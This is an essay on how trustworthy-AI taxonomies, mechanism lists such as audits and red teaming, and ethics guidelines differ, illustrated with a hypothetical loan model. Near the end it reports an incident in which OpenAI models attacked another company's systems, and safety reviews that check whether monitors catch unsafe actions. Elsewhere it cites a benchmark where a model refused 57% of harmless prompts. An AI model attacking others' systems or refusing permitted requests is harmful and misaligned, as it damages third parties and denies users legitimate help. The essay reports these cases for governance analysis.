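# How technical taxonomies, mechanism lists and ethics guidelines classify trustworthy AI

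## What trustworthy AI means and why there are three kinds of list

Trustworthy AI is artificial intelligence that people have good reason to rely on. Researchers, standards bodies and governments apply the term to systems that are accurate, keep working when conditions change, treat people fairly, keep personal data private and produce outputs that someone can explain. A person or organisation must also be accountable for the results. Many of these groups have published lists of what trustworthiness requires, and the lists differ. Some of the differences are real disagreements, but many arise because the lists classify different things, such as properties of a program or duties of the company that sells it.

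Suppose a bank uses a model (a program that has learned from past loans which applicants tend to repay) to decide 1,000 loan applications. Suppose also that the bank finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid, which real banks rarely do. The model gets 900 applications right, approving people who would repay and refusing people who would not, and gets 100 wrong. It is 90% accurate, but that doesn't settle whether anyone should trust it.

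### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude, while trustworthiness is a property. A loan officer who has watched a model get decisions right all month may come to trust it, but whether it deserves that trust depends on the model. Philosophers usually draw the distinction this way, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*. Psychologists agree, according to *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025), a review of how different disciplines use the two words.

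People's trust in a model may not match its trustworthiness. The officer may have good evidence for trusting a model that is not trustworthy, perhaps because last month happened to bring only easy cases. A model can also be trustworthy even if nobody trusts it. Trust is mostly specific to a task, so the officer might sensibly trust the model to assess salaried applicants but not self-employed ones.

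A harder problem is whether a machine can be trustworthy at all. Many philosophers think trust differs from mere reliance because trust can be betrayed. People rely on alarm clocks, for example, but are disappointed rather than betrayed when one breaks. Some of these philosophers add that a trustworthy party must act from goodwill or another suitable motive. On that view, the bank's model could be reliable but never trustworthy. Other philosophers hold that trusting someone just means judging the risk of relying on them to be low. The model could then count as trustworthy, though critics object that this view removes the difference between trust and reliance.

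Writers on AI governance often adopt something close to the second view. In *Update Opacity*, a paper on how users keep up with changing AI systems, Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) read European regulation as defining a system as trustworthy in a context of use insofar as it functions correctly there, which requires it to comply over time with explicit requirements set in advance. This definition makes it unnecessary to ask about the model's motives. The bank's motives can still matter, and several of the lists cover the organisation as well as the machine.

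Research papers use these terms more loosely. *Mapping the Trust Terrain* (2025), which looks at language models in software engineering, reports that research on human-computer interaction tends to treat trust as a user's attitude, while work on machine learning and governance treats trustworthiness as a property of the system. Software engineering papers rarely separate the two. In *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out that "trustworthiness" itself can mean either an attribute of the system or how the system looks to the person deciding whether to trust it. They screened 235 papers containing the word, from two conferences on AI and society, and found that only 43 engaged with it closely enough to study.

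Confusing trust with trustworthiness matters because the two call for different work. A bank can gain some trust by redesigning the screen that shows its model's decisions, without changing the model. Reinhardt (2022), in *Trust and trustworthiness in AI ethics*, reviewed roughly 100 sets of AI guidelines and found that most treat trust as a good to be increased, with only a few warning against too much of it. Reinhardt also argues that making a system trustworthy does not by itself produce trust, since the other party still has to grant it.

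### The ISO/IEC definition

*Trustworthiness* (2022), vocabulary TS 5723 from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, treats trustworthiness as a property, defining it as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". Verifiability includes being measurable and demonstrable by objective evidence. A model that treats every applicant properly therefore falls short if its owner can't show anyone that it does.

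According to the notes to the definition, the relevant characteristics vary with the context, the product and the technology. One note gives fifteen examples, including accuracy, privacy, reliability, robustness, safety, security, transparency and accountability. Fairness and explainability are not among them, probably because the vocabulary covers information technology in general, not just AI. Another note extends trustworthiness to services, data and organisations as well as products.

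A weakness of ISO/IEC's definition is that it depends on what people expect. If applicants have learned to expect nothing from banks, even a poor model meets their expectations. Stakeholders' expectations also conflict. Applicants want approvals, the bank wants few defaults, and rejected applicants want reasons that the bank may prefer not to disclose. The definition provides no way to rank these expectations. Someone has to decide which ones are legitimate, and that decision belongs to ethics and law more than to a technical vocabulary.

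### From trustworthy computing to trustworthy AI

The phrase "trustworthy AI" comes from "trustworthy computing". *Trustworthy AI* (Wing, 2020) traces the older field to *Trust in Cyberspace*, a report that the US National Academies published in 1999, and to a series of research programmes that the US National Science Foundation began in 2001. Industry followed on 15 January 2002, when Bill Gates sent every full-time employee of Microsoft a memo with the subject line "Trustworthy computing". *MS' highest priority must be security* (The Register, 2002) reproduces it in full. Gates wanted computing to be as available, reliable and secure as electricity, water and the telephone, and told staff to choose security whenever it competed with a new feature. He named three key aspects (availability, security and privacy) and wrote that trustworthiness is "a much broader concept than security".

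It was already a little unclear how much broader the meaning was. According to Wing, a Microsoft white paper behind the memo listed four pillars: security, privacy, reliability and business integrity. Business integrity is a quality of a company, so testing the software would not reveal it.

Wing writes that by 2020, two decades of work had settled the meaning of "trustworthy" in computing as a set of overlapping properties: reliability, safety, security, privacy, availability and usability. For AI systems, Wing adds accuracy, robustness, fairness, accountability, transparency, interpretability or explainability (one entry), and a requirement that people collect the data and use the results ethically. Each entry comes with a short question, such as how sensitive the outcome is to a change in the input (robustness) or who or what is responsible for the outcome (accountability). The final entry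 is "others, yet to be identified".

Wing is mainly interested in proving that a system has such properties. She writes the task as D, M ⊨ P, meaning that, given assumptions about the data D, the model M satisfies the property P. For the bank, P might be that a 1% change in an applicant's stated income, with all else equal, never turns an approval into a refusal. D would describe the kinds of applicant for whom the bank wants this to hold. Robustness, some versions of fairness and some versions of privacy have mathematical definitions that can serve as P. Wing notes that transparency and ethics do not have them yet and perhaps never will. She does not discuss accountability at this point, but it seems no easier to define mathematically, because facts about the model and the applicants do not determine who at the bank must answer for a wrongful refusal.

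### What makes a good taxonomy

A taxonomy divides a subject into named classes by a stated or implied rule. People who want to find, count or compare things need one, and whether it works depends on the rule. According to Bowker and Star's *Sorting Things Out* (1999), a study of classification systems and their social effects, an ideal taxonomy applies consistent principles of division, has classes that do not overlap, and covers everything in its field.

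Dividing on a single basis helps keep classes from overlapping. Frické's *Logical division*, an encyclopedia article on the formal rules, borrows an old textbook example that divides men into Americans, Englishmen, Irishmen, Frenchmen, Germans, mechanics and artists. The example uses two bases, nationality and occupation, so a French artist belongs to two classes. Dividing by nationality alone would avoid this, except for people with dual nationality. Full coverage is harder to be sure of when the subject is the real world rather than something abstract like triangles. The usual remedy is to add a last class for everything else.

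Wing's list fails all three tests, and Wing does not claim that it passes. It has more than one basis of division, since most entries concern how the system behaves, but accountability concerns who is responsible and the ethical entry concerns what people do with data and results. The classes also overlap. For example, a loan model that reverses its decision because a clerk rounded a figure lacks robustness and arguably reliability too. Finally, the list ends in the kind of catch-all class that Frické describes, with nothing in it yet. ISO/IEC presents its examples as only a selection. Li, Qi and colleagues (2021) cover eight aspects in their well-known survey, *Trustworthy AI*, and warn that these are "not orthogonal". The guidelines Reinhardt discusses do no better as a group, since no single principle is linked to trustworthiness in all of them, and Reinhardt worries that the word is becoming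 an umbrella for everything people consider good.

Bowker and Star would not be alarmed by this, because no working classification they examined met the three conditions, and they doubt that any could. The International Classification of Diseases, one of their main cases, mixes at least four principles of division, yet doctors and governments have used it and its predecessors for over a century. They also distinguish a classification from a nomenclature, which is only an agreed set of names, like the street names of Paris, which refer to battles, trees and politicians. Many lists of trustworthy AI are closer to nomenclatures. That may be good enough for a checklist, since the bank only wastes some time if it checks the same fault under both robustness and reliability.

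The overlaps cause more problems when someone counts papers or compares frameworks. Counts of papers on robustness and on reliability depend on where the counter puts papers that cover both. Two frameworks can also use exactly the same terms but mean different things by them. It therefore helps to know at least which principle a list mostly uses to divide its categories.

### Three kinds of list

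The ISO/IEC definition suggests one way to sort the lists, although ISO/IEC do not use it for that. The definition refers to an ability, expectations and verification, and each of these has its own kind of list.

Technology-focused taxonomies, such as Li and colleagues' survey, classify properties of AI systems and the techniques that produce or measure them. They deal mainly with the ability.

Mechanism lists classify practices and tools that let outsiders check a developer's claims. For example, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) recommends audits and incident sharing.

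Principle-based guidelines classify values and obligations, so they are relevant to deciding which expectations matter for trustworthy AI. The best known are the seven requirements that a European Union expert group published in 2019.

Robustness has a place in all three kinds of list. As a property, it is how well the bank's model performs when its inputs change. A practice that addresses it might be a red-team exercise, in which people attack the model on purpose to find its faults. As an obligation, it is something the bank owes its customers, whether or not anyone has measured it. Saying that a list "includes robustness" could therefore mean three very different things.

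This division is a tool for analysis, and few documents fit entirely within one kind. Brundage and colleagues count privacy-preserving machine learning, a family of techniques, among their mechanisms. Li and colleagues add advice on management to their technical survey. The European guidelines include technical robustness among their requirements. The division also leaves out some lists, such as catalogues of the harms AI might do. But it sorts lists by a single criterion, what their entries are, and other authors have drawn a similar distinction. Li and colleagues, for instance, group earlier reviews into those about research, those about engineering, and non-technical ones about guidelines, standards and management.

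Even two lists of the same kind can classify an item differently. Pileggi (2026), in *An ontological approach to foster the convergence, interoperability and operationalization of frameworks*, built a machine-readable vocabulary that links Australia's AI ethics principles to the European guidelines. Accountability is a principle in one framework and a requirement in the other. Pileggi declared the two entries equivalent, which is a reasonable repair, but it assumes that the term means the same thing in both frameworks.

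*The epistemologies of trust* (2026) attributes the lack of an agreed definition to four worldviews: some people see trust as a matter of measurement, some as a social contract, some as a question of power, and some as everyday checking. That may well be right, but the paper grew out of a discussion among heads of research institutes at George Washington University, which is thin evidence for the claim. Some of the variety arises simply because people wrote these lists for different purposes.

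### Five aspects and three questions about a loan

Five aspects of trustworthy AI recur often enough to compare across the three kinds of list. The working definitions below are deliberately plain, and many authors use the same terms more narrowly or more broadly.

| Aspect | Working definition | Nearest characteristic in the ISO/IEC vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | How well a system keeps performing when inputs or conditions change, by accident or by attack | Robustness |
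| Explainability | How far one can say how a system arrived at an output | None of its own; transparency comes closest |
| Fairness | How far a system avoids treating people or groups differently without good reason | None |
| Privacy | How well a system and the people running it protect information about individuals from improper collection, use or disclosure | Privacy, in the wider sense of freedom from intrusion into a person's private life |
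| Accountability | An identifiable person or organisation must answer for a system's effects, and others can make them put those effects right | Accountability, both as the tracing of actions to whoever took them and as an organisation's obligation to account for what it does |

People who work with different kinds of list would start with different questions about the invented bank. An engineer would ask whether the model would still get about 900 decisions right if the next 1,000 applicants came from another region or had worked out which answers lead to approval. An auditor would ask what records and access the bank can provide so that an outsider can confirm the figure of 900 and identify the 100 applicants the model got wrong. A regulator would ask what the bank owes the people it wrongly refused, and who at the bank is responsible for putting things right.

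## How technology-focused taxonomies sort the aspects

Technology-focused taxonomies suit readers like the bank's engineer, who wants to know what to build and how to test it. They rarely include explicit criteria for giving an aspect its own heading, but an aspect seems to need an existing body of techniques, and preferably a metric.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021) come close to stating this rule in *Trustworthy AI: A Computational Perspective*, a survey of six "dimensions". They write that other dimensions, such as human agency and oversight, are as important as these six but have little literature, "especially for computational methods". They therefore leave the others to a chapter on future directions.

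### Three lists from 2019 to 2021

*The relationship between trust in AI and trustworthy machine learning technologies* (Toreini, Aitken and colleagues, 2019) uses only four classes: fairness, explainability, auditability and safety. The survey by Li and colleagues, published in the same year as Liu's, uses eight. The table roughly matches the three sets of headings by subject.

| Subject | Toreini and colleagues | Liu and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
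|---|---|---|---|
| Coping with attacks and change | Safety | Safety and robustness | Robustness; generalisation |
| Equal treatment | Fairness | Non-discrimination and fairness | Fairness |
| Understanding the system | Explainability | Explainability | Explainability; transparency |
| Personal data | Part of safety | Privacy | Privacy protection |
| Outside scrutiny and responsibility | Auditability | Auditability and accountability | Accountability |
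| Other | None | Environmental well-being | Reproducibility |

Toreini and colleagues began with organisational research rather than with technology. In that research, people judge whether another party deserves trust by its ability, benevolence and integrity, and later researchers added predictability. Toreini and colleagues also borrowed a framework that sorts the qualities affecting trust in a technology into three groups: humane (such as whether it suits a person's culture and lets them try it out), environmental (such as whether the institution behind it keeps its promises) and technological (such as whether it performs as claimed). They also drew on AI policy documents for their list.

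But none of this yields exactly four classes, so the team relied on its own knowledge of the technologies and chose classes it thought technologists would find natural. That is a reasonable way to make a list, but it means the theory of trust serves more as background than as the source of the four classes. Another team could have started from the same material and made privacy a fifth class.

Toreini and colleagues then matched their classes to 32 policy documents from 2016 to 2019, whose publishers range from Google to the Monetary Authority of Singapore. For each document, they recorded whether it emphasises a class, mentions it or leaves it out. They conclude that these technologies have some relevance to every document, but warn that the match is coarse. A policy document may say only that biased algorithms discriminate, while the technical literature already had at least 21 mathematical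 definitions of fairness, so the bank can't work out from a tick in the fairness column which definition its model has to meet.

Another problem is that the table has columns only for the four classes, so it omits any demand that no technology meets. Many of the documents came from a review by Jessica Fjeld and colleagues, which sorted the documents' demands into eight groups. Two of those groups, human control of technology and professional responsibility, have no column. The table is decent evidence that policymakers want these four kinds of technology, but it could hardly have shown that they want something else.

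The auditability class shows how available techniques shape a category. Toreini and colleagues define it as technology that lets third parties supervise, challenge or monitor a model. Much of the research they cite for it comes from databases and cloud computing and concerns provenance, meaning records of where data came from and what happened to it. Such records might help an auditor trace a wrongful refusal to a corrupted file, but they wouldn't establish who at the bank is accountable for it. Accountability is not one of the four classes, although the paper appeared at a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, most likely because software can't take responsibility.

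Liu and colleagues name 13 properties of trustworthy AI from technical, user and social perspectives, but use only six headings. Usability, availability and obedience to the law are among the 13 but have no heading. Environmental well-being has one, which the implied rule would explain, since energy use can be measured. They cite an estimate that training BERT, an early language model, emitted around 1,400 pounds of carbon dioxide, comparable to a return flight across America.

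Li and colleagues divide their eight aspects into technical requirements (robustness, generalisation, explainability, transparency and reproducibility) and ethical ones (fairness, privacy and accountability). In a footnote, they say only that they follow earlier work in excluding transparency from the ethical group, but their definition better explains the choice. They treat an AI system as software and ask its makers to disclose information about its whole life, including its purpose, data sources and performance. Software engineers have long had a similar requirement. Still, people usually assess transparency with checklists and user studies, so in practice it doesn't look especially technical.

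Generalisation is how accurately a model makes predictions about data it has not seen. Li and colleagues admit that discussions of trustworthy AI seldom mention it, but they include it because a system has to work on realistic data and because collecting and labelling new data for every setting is expensive. It overlaps with robustness, since both cover what happens if the bank's next applicants come from another region. Someone writing ethics guidelines would probably see no need for both. But machine learning researchers have a long-standing theory of generalisation and many datasets for testing it, which is enough under the implied rule to list it separately.

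The division into technical and ethical requirements does not match what researchers can and can't measure. Li and colleagues describe how to evaluate each aspect. Researchers can use statistical measures for fairness and mathematical proofs for privacy, although both are on the ethical side. Explainability is on the technical side but has no agreed metric, so researchers use stand-ins such as the depth of a decision tree, or ask people whether an explanation satisfied them. For accountability, they mostly use checklists. Li and colleagues treat accountability as an overall evaluation of the other seven requirements.

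### What more detail gains

In *Survey of Trustworthy AI*, Wu, Li and Bouvry (2023) call the choice of how far to trust an AI system a "meta-decision", a decision about how to decide. Their taxonomy is much more extensive, with 3 domains, 10 dimensions, 33 implementation models and 106 schemes. The domains are levels of trust: articulate trust, which people spell out as in a contract; authentic trust, which they give while knowing the risks; and basic trust, which they take for granted. The dimensions are close to Li and colleagues' aspects, with additions such as data governance and sustainability. The models are types of solution, and the schemes are individual tools.

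One branch runs from authentic trust to privacy, then to federated learning (in which several parties train a model together without pooling their data), and then to particular methods such as differential privacy, which adds random noise to hide individuals. This helps an engineer more than a list that stops at "privacy" because it names methods to try and notes their drawbacks. For differential privacy, the drawback is that the noise makes the data less useful.

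The extra levels don't make the boundaries clearer. Wu and colleagues group techniques by overall similarity, call the dimensions "highly intertwined" and allow users to put any dimension under any domain. Their abstract pairs robustness with safety, but the body of the survey pairs it with reliability, which is in a different domain. The number of robustness techniques counted in each domain would therefore depend on which version was used.

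The lowest level may also be little more than an index of publications. Wu and colleagues narrowed more than 1,000 publications down to about a hundred, or roughly one per scheme. Some parts of the taxonomy have no techniques at all. On accountability, they mainly discuss obstacles that are more organisational than software problems, such as the large number of people who work on any one system and the habit of blaming the computer.

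### Language models: eight headings and six scores

Large language models, which generate text in response to requests, have led to new headings because they can fail in ways a loan model can't, such as inventing facts or explaining how to commit a crime. In *TrustLLM*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2024) reviewed 600 papers from the previous five years and named eight dimensions: truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy, machine ethics, transparency and accountability. Li and colleagues' list has no separate headings for truthfulness, safety or machine ethics (whether a model behaves morally). It does have one for generalisation, which *TrustLLM* includes under robustness.

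Sun and colleagues then tested 16 models on more than 30 datasets, but only for the first six dimensions. They left out the last two because of "the difficulty of benchmarking transparency and accountability". A benchmark is a set of tasks with a method for scoring the answers. On one of theirs, Meta's Llama2-7b refused to respond to 57% of a set of harmless prompts. Such a test cannot establish what data Meta used or who will answer for a mistake, because a model's replies are not reliable evidence about either.

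The difficulty therefore lies partly in the method. The checklists that Li and colleagues describe could be applied to a developer's documentation, but the resulting score would be for the developer, not the model. Sun and colleagues discuss transparency and accountability at length, and they criticise the makers of some models that did well, such as ERNIE, for not disclosing how they achieved it, but this criticism doesn't affect any model's score.

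Other taxonomies of the period use different headings. *DecodingTrust*, a 2023 benchmark of GPT models, has eight perspectives. Three are kinds of robustness, and none is transparency or accountability. *Determinants of LLM-assisted Decision-Making* (2024) summarises seven categories proposed by another group led by a researcher named Liu. These include explainability but not accountability, and leaks of private information fall under safety.

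*On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (Huang, Gao et al., 2025) presents TrustGen, a benchmark that is the most direct successor to TrustLLM. TrustGen generates new test cases over time so that models can't memorise the answers. For language models, it keeps TrustLLM's six scores and adds a seventh for advanced AI risk. It gives models that handle both images and text six scores, leaving out advanced AI risk, and text-to-image models five, leaving out machine ethics as well. The paper discusses agents, which carry out tasks rather than only answering questions, but doesn't include a separate benchmark for them.

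TrustGen still does not score transparency or accountability, but both appear in eight guidelines that Huang and colleagues distilled from laws, regulations and company policies. Under one guideline, developers should be identifiable and responsible for what their models do, with audits to enforce this. In effect, the paper contains both principle-based guidelines and a technology-focused taxonomy, and the two aspects that are hard to benchmark appear only in the guidelines.

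Some later papers use only some of TrustLLM's eight dimensions or apply them to something else. *Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs* (2026) compares small language models with larger ones that engineers have compressed, and its table for pruned models (those with parts removed to save space) includes scores only for ethics, privacy, robustness and fairness. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) keeps all eight dimensions but applies them to the explanations that models give. *Development and validation of a scale assessing perceived trustworthiness* turns TrustLLM into a questionnaire, which does cover transparency and accountability. But it asks people how trustworthy they find the language model they mainly use, so the answers describe users' perceptions and may be wrong about the model or its developer.

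### What the rule favours

The best argument for requiring techniques and metrics is that outsiders can check the results. In Huang and colleagues' table of overall scores, for example, 16 of the 19 language models have the same score for fairness as for privacy, to two decimal places. This is almost certainly a copying error, and it also affects the averages, but a careful reader can find it in a minute or two. A company's statement that its model is fair and private gives readers nothing comparable to check.

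Checkable scores still depend on the choice of headings. In *DecodingTrust*, GPT-4 came first on three perspectives and Llama 2 on four. All three of GPT-4's wins were for kinds of robustness, so it would have had at most one if robustness had been a single heading. The 2026 table of pruned models has a similar problem, because the overall score is a plain average of the four headings:

| Pruned model in *Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs* | Ethics | Privacy | Robustness | Fairness | Overall |
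|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unstructured-Sparsegpt | 81.12% | 58.40% | 63.84% | 38.43% | 60.45% |
| 4:8-Wanda | 74.87% | 52.70% | 63.57% | 54.50% | 61.41% |

The Wanda model scores worse on three of the four headings but higher overall. Without the fairness column, it would be about four points behind. Neither ranking is wrong, but which model is called "more trustworthy" depends on what someone decided to count.

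A more serious objection is that the rule favours what researchers can measure on a model. The bank's engineer could test how often small changes in an application alter the decision, or compare error rates between groups of applicants. But a list that follows the rule has no obvious place for whether a loan officer may overrule the model, or whether a refused applicant can get a person to review the case. Liu and colleagues say that what they omit matters too, but a bank that turns their six headings into a checklist will probably leave that warning out.

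### The life-cycle reply

The surveys reply that a heading is only a starting point and that developers must deal with each aspect across a system's whole life cycle. Li and colleagues, who worked at the Chinese retailer JD.com, argue this from an industrial perspective. They divide the life cycle into data preparation, algorithm design, development, deployment and management, and say that a failure at any stage can undermine the whole system.

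Li and colleagues use robustness as their main example. At the bank, engineers would clean the loan records, train the model to withstand manipulated applications, and test it on malicious inputs before release. After release, the bank would need a fail-safe for when the model malfunctions, and staff who know its limits and report new kinds of attack. Li and colleagues also want safety engineers to oversee high-stakes systems and independent auditors to certify them.

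Toreini and colleagues describe a "chain of trust" that runs from collecting data to using the finished model. They point out that an improvement early in the chain may affect trust only much later. Cleaner data might make the bank's decisions less biased, for example, but applicants have no reason to trust the bank more until they see better results or read about them.

Thinking about the whole life cycle also helps with conflicts between aspects, which engineers could miss if they work through one heading at a time. Li and colleagues note that protecting private data can make it harder to explain a decision in detail. Liu and colleagues report that some defences against manipulated inputs make it easier for an attacker to work out whose data trained the model.

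In an appendix, Li and colleagues sort recent work into multidisciplinary research, engineering practices and institutionalisation. The research includes technical methods and studies of how AI affects society and how companies should manage it. Engineering practices include toolkits for fairness, explainability and robustness, and institutionalisation covers guidelines, standards and laws. They cite an OECD survey that found three common types of tool: technical tools, procedural tools that guide implementation, and educational tools that train people. They judge that even Google's tools, which cover several stages from defining a problem to deploying a model, are not enough to guide industry through the whole life cycle.

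The appendix also suggests that the eight aspects are less settled than the main text implies. Li and colleagues list the requirements that researchers have addressed in face recognition, self-driving cars and language processing. Reproducibility does not appear under any of the three, and language processing has an entry for value alignment, which is not one of the eight aspects.

The life-cycle reply is convincing for aspects that already have a heading. The bank can learn from it that buying a robust model is not enough, and roughly what else to do and when. The reply is less useful for aspects without a heading, because a team that asks about robustness and fairness at all five stages still has no prompt to ask about human oversight. Li and colleagues partly make up for this by adding documentation, audits and the duties of particular staff, but these are not properties of a system. An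 independent auditor's certificate, for example, is evidence that someone outside the company has examined the model, and the bank's engineer can't produce it with a better training method.

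## How mechanism-focused lists sort practices and evidence

Mechanism-focused lists collect things that an organisation does or installs so that other people can check its claims. An auditor's certificate is a typical entry, though it fits badly into a list of system properties. Brundage and colleagues follow this rule closely in their 2020 report, where they use "mechanism" for any process, system or approach that provides or generates evidence about behaviour.

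Brundage and colleagues start from the problem that outsiders could rarely tell whether an AI developer was following its own ethics principles, which more than 80 AI organisations had published by then. They compare this with air travel, where passengers trust an aircraft because of the technology, laws and institutions that keep aircraft safe, not because its manufacturer advertises a commitment to safety.

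### Verifiable claims

The report defines verifiable claims as "falsifiable statements" and says people can use evidence and arguments to assess how likely they are to be true. A bank's claim that it cares about fairness is hardly verifiable, but if the bank claims that its model approves men and women at rates within two percentage points of each other, an auditor with its records could show that claim to be false.

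This standard is looser than the mathematical proof Wing wants. Brundage and colleagues mostly discuss claims that nobody can prove with certainty but that evidence can make more or less likely.

Brundage and colleagues use "trustworthy" in a narrow sense, to describe developers who routinely provide enough evidence for their claims. A bank that openly documented its loan model's 60% accuracy would qualify, although few people would want that model to decide their loans. They accept that trustworthiness in the broad sense also depends on a developer's values, whether it involves the people its system affects, and what those people can do when something goes wrong.

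### The ten mechanisms

The report sorts its mechanisms into three groups. Institutional mechanisms concern people's incentives and conduct, software mechanisms concern particular AI systems, and hardware mechanisms concern the physical computers. It concentrates on claims about safety, security, fairness and privacy because its authors knew those subjects best. The authors don't match every mechanism to these subjects, so some entries in the last column below are inferred from their examples.

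| Group | Mechanism | Problem it addresses | Claims it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutional | Third-party audits | Outsiders can't see how a developer works | All four |
| Institutional | Red-team exercises | Developers overlook faults that an attacker would find | Safety and security |
| Institutional | Bias and safety bounties | Outsiders have little incentive to look for faults and no formal way to report them | Fairness and safety, perhaps also security and privacy |
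| Institutional | Incident sharing | Developers seldom publicise their failures | Mainly safety |
| Software | Audit trails | Nobody can trace the steps in making and running a system | Mainly safety, and the others by helping auditors |
| Software | Interpretability | Nobody can see why a model produces its outputs | Safety and fairness, mostly through audits |
| Software | Privacy-preserving machine learning | Protective techniques exist, but few developers can use them and standards are lacking | Privacy and some aspects of security |
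| Hardware | Secure hardware | Specialised AI chips lack protections available on ordinary ones | Privacy and security |
| Hardware | Precise measurement of computing power | Developers report their use of it in ways that are hard to compare | None directly |
| Hardware | Computing power for academics | Universities can't afford to test large systems | None directly, but any of the four through independent tests |

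Audits have the widest scope. A bank that can't publish its customers' records can show them to an auditor in confidence, and the auditor then reports publicly whether the bank's claims are accurate. Brundage and colleagues call auditing a "meta-mechanism" because auditors can also assess how well a company carries out the other practices, such as red teaming.

The difficulty is deciding who audits and who pays. Options in the report include a body with government-backed powers to punish, private experts, and internal audits with published results. Another is a "regulatory market", in which a government sets the outcome and private organisations compete to design and run the detailed oversight.

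Red teaming and bounties are both ways to find faults, but a red team is usually a dedicated group, while a bounty pays anyone who finds a problem. Companies have an economic reason not to share incidents, because the one that reports a failure risks its reputation while everyone else, including its competitors, learns from it. A neutral third party could help by collecting reports confidentially and removing the names. Even then, Brundage and colleagues note that proving every incident had been shared would take further mechanisms.

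An audit trail works like an aircraft's flight recorder. At the bank, it might record which version of the model refused an applicant, what data went into that version and who approved it.

One hardware entry is the secure enclave, an isolated part of a computer that protects data and programs even if an intruder has broken into the rest of the machine. iPhones store face data in one. Enclaves can slow down machine learning. In one test the report cites, training an image-recognition model inside an enclave took 12.9 minutes per pass through the data instead of 12.3, and accuracy was 90.8% instead of 92.4%.

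Measuring computing power helps indirectly. If a company owns far more than its reported projects used, an auditor has a reason to ask how the rest was used. Giving academics computing power fits the rule least well, because it would come from governments rather than from the developer whose claims need checking.

Brundage and colleagues chose ten mechanisms that they knew well and that had an obvious next step. They also mention many others, such as impact assessments and mathematical verification of software.

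### Properties that become tools

Explainability is one of the eight aspects in the survey by Li and colleagues, so a system that lacks it falls short of the survey's standard. Brundage and colleagues treat interpretability, a term they use in a similar sense, as a tool for assessing risks and auditing, so a model with a long record of good performance may be acceptable to them even if nobody understands how it works. They want more interpretability for bank loans, because a refused applicant needs to know what to change.

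According to the report, an interpretability method's explanations should give the user enough insight and accurately reflect how the model works. Accuracy is hard to test because researchers would have to know already how the model works, and then they wouldn't need the method. But an auditor depends on that accuracy, because a clear but wrong explanation creates what the report calls "unjustified trust".

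Mechanism-focused lists still treat privacy as a property that developers make claims about, but they list the techniques that protect it separately. The taxonomy by Wu and colleagues puts federated learning under privacy, as a way of providing it. Brundage and colleagues value the same technique partly as evidence, because customers whose raw data never leaves their phones don't have to take a company's word that its staff aren't reading it.

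The evidence is incomplete because a trained model can still memorise and reveal some of the data. Customers may also expect more from the word "private" than a formal guarantee such as differential privacy provides.

Robustness and fairness have no entries, but both appear in the report's examples of claims that software mechanisms might support. One such claim is that a system is robust to natural changes in its data, and another is that its decisions show statistical parity (equal rates of favourable decisions across demographic groups). According to the report, mathematical certificates of robustness usually give meaningful guarantees only for a limited range of inputs.

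Fairness is one of the four main subjects Brundage and colleagues discuss, although their headings don't name it, and bias bounties exist to find failures of it. Someone who counted how many frameworks "include fairness" by reading headings would therefore miss this one, and would probably also wrongly count interpretability as a property that the report demands.

### The OECD's wider catalogue

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses a different framework to compare tools that help people put its AI principles into practice. Its *Tools for trustworthy AI* (2021) divides them into technical, procedural and educational tools, the classes that Li and colleagues cite. Procedural tools include guidance on risk management and product development. Educational tools are meant for people affected by AI systems as well as those who work with them.

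This division is based on the form the help takes. Brundage and colleagues would count many technical tools as software mechanisms and many procedural ones as institutional mechanisms, but none of their ten mechanisms is a training course. A course might make the bank's loan officers better at spotting the model's mistakes, but it gives a refused applicant no way to check anything. Neither does a program that reduces bias without producing a record that others can see. The OECD's looser rule admits tools that improve a system as well as tools that provide evidence about one.

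The result is a much longer list. The OECD's online catalogue had 938 tools on 17 July 2025, according to *A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools* (Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues, 2026). Of these, 24 were trust or quality marks, which label AI as trustworthy if it meets certain criteria.

Transparency was the most common objective, followed by fairness and robustness. Far fewer tools addressed explainability, digital security or environmental sustainability. Technical tools most often addressed transparency, robustness and fairness, while procedural tools most often addressed transparency, fairness and privacy. Educational tools were the least common type.

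Papademas and colleagues think that developers have built what is easiest or most in demand. That is plausible, because the bank could document its training data much more easily than it could explain a particular refusal. But the researchers adopted the OECD's labels without checking them, and they acknowledge that the line between explainability and transparency is unclear, so some of the gap between the two could come from labelling. The counts also measure how many tools are available rather than how widely they are used, and one good security tool that every bank runs might matter more than fifty unused checklists.

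The marks mostly deal with testing a finished system and monitoring it in use, and much less with design or data collection. This partly follows from what a mark is for, since an outsider can't test the behaviour of a system that doesn't exist yet. But an audit trail of the kind Brundage and colleagues describe could begin earlier, when the bank first decides what the model should predict.

The marks are also aimed mainly at data scientists, developers and business leaders, and seldom at policymakers. Papademas and colleagues infer that companies use marks to police themselves. The audience alone is not enough to show this, because a scheme for developers can still have an independent assessor. The inference also rests on only 24 marks.

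### Reviews and safety cases in 2026

Several people who wrote the 2020 report, including Brundage, worked at OpenAI. The company's recent practices include some that the report recommended and some that it did not list. OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk* on 18 November 2026, after a July incident in which its models attacked the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), a model and its safeguards must now pass a safety review before employees can use the model outside the research environment, and again before public release.

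Before employees get access, OpenAI tests whether the model behaves as intended and whether monitors can detect unsafe actions. Before release, it runs more safety tests and examines alerts from internal use, and outside parties test the most capable models. The reviews seem to have some influence on releases, as OpenAI says it held back GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its standards.

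Whether such a review counts as a mechanism depends on who can see it. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026), an internal Safety Advisory Group may check the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. Neither gives the public direct access to the evidence. The outside tests and the company's policy of disclosing some incidents are closer to what Brundage and colleagues meant by a mechanism, although the advisory group settles disagreements about what to disclose.

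OpenAI also wants to develop safety cases, which its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) describes as structured, evidence-based arguments about risk. Other safety-critical industries already use them. In 2020, Brundage and colleagues pointed auditors to a related method that breaks a case down into claims, arguments and evidence.

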